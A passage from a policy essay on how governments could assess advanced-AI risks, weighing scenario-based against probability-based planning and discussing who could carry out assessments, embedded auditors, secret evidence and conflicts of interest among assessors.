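Mengesha and colleagues would reply that a government that waits for experts to agree on a probability may never act, because their estimates are so far apart. If the same measures rank highest under most decision rules, a government can start with those while experts continue to debate the probability. Two of their suggestions require few resources: naming the institution that would lead in each kind of crisis, and checking in advance whether officials have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.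 Anyone who has a forecast can include it by giving some scenarios more weight.

This reply works for cheap measures but not for expensive ones. Counting every scenario equally is also an implicit judgement about likelihood. The team acknowledges that, without explicit weights, the choice of scenarios determines the weighting. Its scenarios fit the British government's Take-Off future better than Slow Burn, in which most of them could not happen. A minister who expected slow progress would have good reason to discount the results.

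The two methods work better together. Planners can use capability-based planning to identify low-cost preparations and test whether they would work. When deciding whether to fund a billion-pound programme, ministers also need a chain of probabilities, however rough, to compare AI with their other problems.

### Who could do the work

The people with the best access to advanced AI are usually the least independent. Developers can examine unreleased models but have a commercial interest in the findings. Intelligence agencies know the most about foreign projects but have an interest in protecting their budgets. Academics may have neither interest, but they often see only what a company releases. Wisakanto and colleagues find the same tension between insiders' access and outsiders' independence in safety audits, and they ask assessors to record how much access they had. A reassuring conclusion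 should count for less if the assessors could only send questions to a model than if they could examine its inner workings.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the US government place its own auditors inside AI companies, much as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. It also recommended regular interviews with employees and a hotline staffed by specialists. In one of its scenarios, some employees fear that a new system threatens national security but do not know whom to tell. METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI showed that outsiders can learn a lot from such access, although OpenAI set some of the terms. Permanent inspectors with a legal right of entry would not have to negotiate those terms, but after years in the same building they might become too sympathetic to the company.

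Secret evidence poses a separate difficulty, particularly in judging a rival's advantage. A government could publish its method, its paths and all the reasoning that does not depend on secret intelligence, and let a panel of security-cleared outsiders examine the rest. It could also state whether the secret material raised, lowered or did not change the public judgement. Readers would then not have to guess, as Klippenstein did, what an agency's silence meant.

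The January report by the Federation of American Scientists proposes a central government office for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from American agencies. Such an office could combine secret evidence with technical tests. It should not belong to a department whose main job is to promote the AI industry, or one that would receive more money if the threat looked worse.

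Any arrangement will involve conflicts of interest. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, and may own shares or hope to return. Funders can also have interests. The Federation's report discloses that it was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave few experts. A more practical rule would be to publish each assessor's funding and past employers, exclude anyone with a current financial stake, and include people who are known to disagree.

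Even a well-designed body would have authority only in its own country. Its inspectors could not enter a rival's laboratories, so it would probably have weaker evidence about a rival's advantage than about domestic systems.
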